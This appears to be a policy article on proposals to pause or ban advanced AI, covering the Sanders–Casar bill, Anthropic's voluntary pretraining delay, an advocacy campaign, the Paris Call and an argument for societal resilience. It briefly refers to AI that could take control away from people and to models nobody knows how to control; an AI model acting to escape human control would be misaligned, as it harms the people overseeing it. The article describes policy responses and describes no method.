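Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill in September. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses people in most fields or could take control away from them. It would also pause the development of any model trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. People who recklessly broke some of its provisions could face 20 years in prison.

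The threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, and roughly the amount the most advanced models had used by mid-2024. Developers could not modify or fine-tune covered models during the pause. If the bill has no exception for safety repairs, OpenAI could not retrain ChatGPT to respond better to a suicidal teenager. The length of the pause would also depend on how quickly the department is staffed. A president who wanted a permanent halt could leave it short of staff, while the companies would have a strong incentive to help fill it quickly, perhaps with their own former employees.

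After the pause, companies would need authorisation to develop advanced models and approval to deploy them. The department could order a dangerous system off the internet, and the bill calls for international agreements to prevent superintelligence abroad (Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*). Without such agreements, the ban would be open to the objection critics made to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, that another country might build the system first.

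Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he still believed that companies could build it safely. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Casar replied. OpenAI has suggested raising limits on AI's intelligence gradually as safety methods improve, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. For several years this could have the same effect as a ban, since both would hold back models that nobody knew how to control. If researchers learned how to control them, OpenAI would build superintelligence, while Sanders would still forbid it.

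Sanders intends to reintroduce the bill in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. They will have 56 senators, so they will need at least four Republicans to pass a bill that requires 60 votes. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate. In September Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever wanted rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

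### Pauses the companies chose

OpenAI itself decides which safeguards are enough to end its pause in training its most capable models. A pause in training also leaves a company free to release models it has already trained and use them in its research.

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.) He said no incident had prompted the delay and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

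The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a median estimate in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. That is about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits. The ratio is plausible because Anthropic's researchers can keep working on the methods they will use in January, and its competitors can keep training. The forecast rests on uncertain assumptions, but even if the true figure were five times larger, the delay would postpone those capabilities by only about two weeks.

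The delay may still be worthwhile for Anthropic's own security, which was its stated purpose, but it also shows that one company can do little about the general pace of AI development. Amodei concludes from this that the rules should bind every developer, while Public Citizen concludes that voluntary restraint has failed.

Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei's proposed law would make everyone wait 60 to 90 days. The difference is a fair measure of how much more a company will accept when its competitors have to accept it too.

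Irreplaceable, an advocacy group run by Phil Aroneanu, thinks Congress needs a real halt in AI development to write good laws. In the first week of December it launched a campaign costing at least $1 million and modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. That movement wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building nuclear weapons at the same time and to check on each other, while Irreplaceable's campaign asks Congress to halt AI development in the United States. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". This is better evidence than the campaigners' own surveys, but people who gave that answer may only want development to slow down.

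### The Paris Call and the argument for resilience

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

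Prompt alerts could still be valuable. Irregular, the testing firm involved in most of the summer's break-ins, made the same configuration error with several companies, and an early warning from one might have led the others to check their own tests. The promise to allow testing is much less valuable because a company can decide when testing is appropriate.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will soon remake society and the defence of the status quo. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as proofs and programs, and on open-ended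 ones. Partly for that reason, they take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence.

The three researchers want institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. For example, secure computers and tested backups make a hospital safer no matter who built the model that attacks it. None of the seven measures in the table would provide this resilience, although OpenAI's blueprint has a section on it and in August more than 100 companies asked governments to help pay for cyber defence.

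Their argument about slow adoption is more convincing for law firms and hospitals than for criminals, who can try a new tool without institutional approval. If attackers adopt AI faster than their targets do, the targets may not have enough time to build resilience, and slower AI development would help give them that time.
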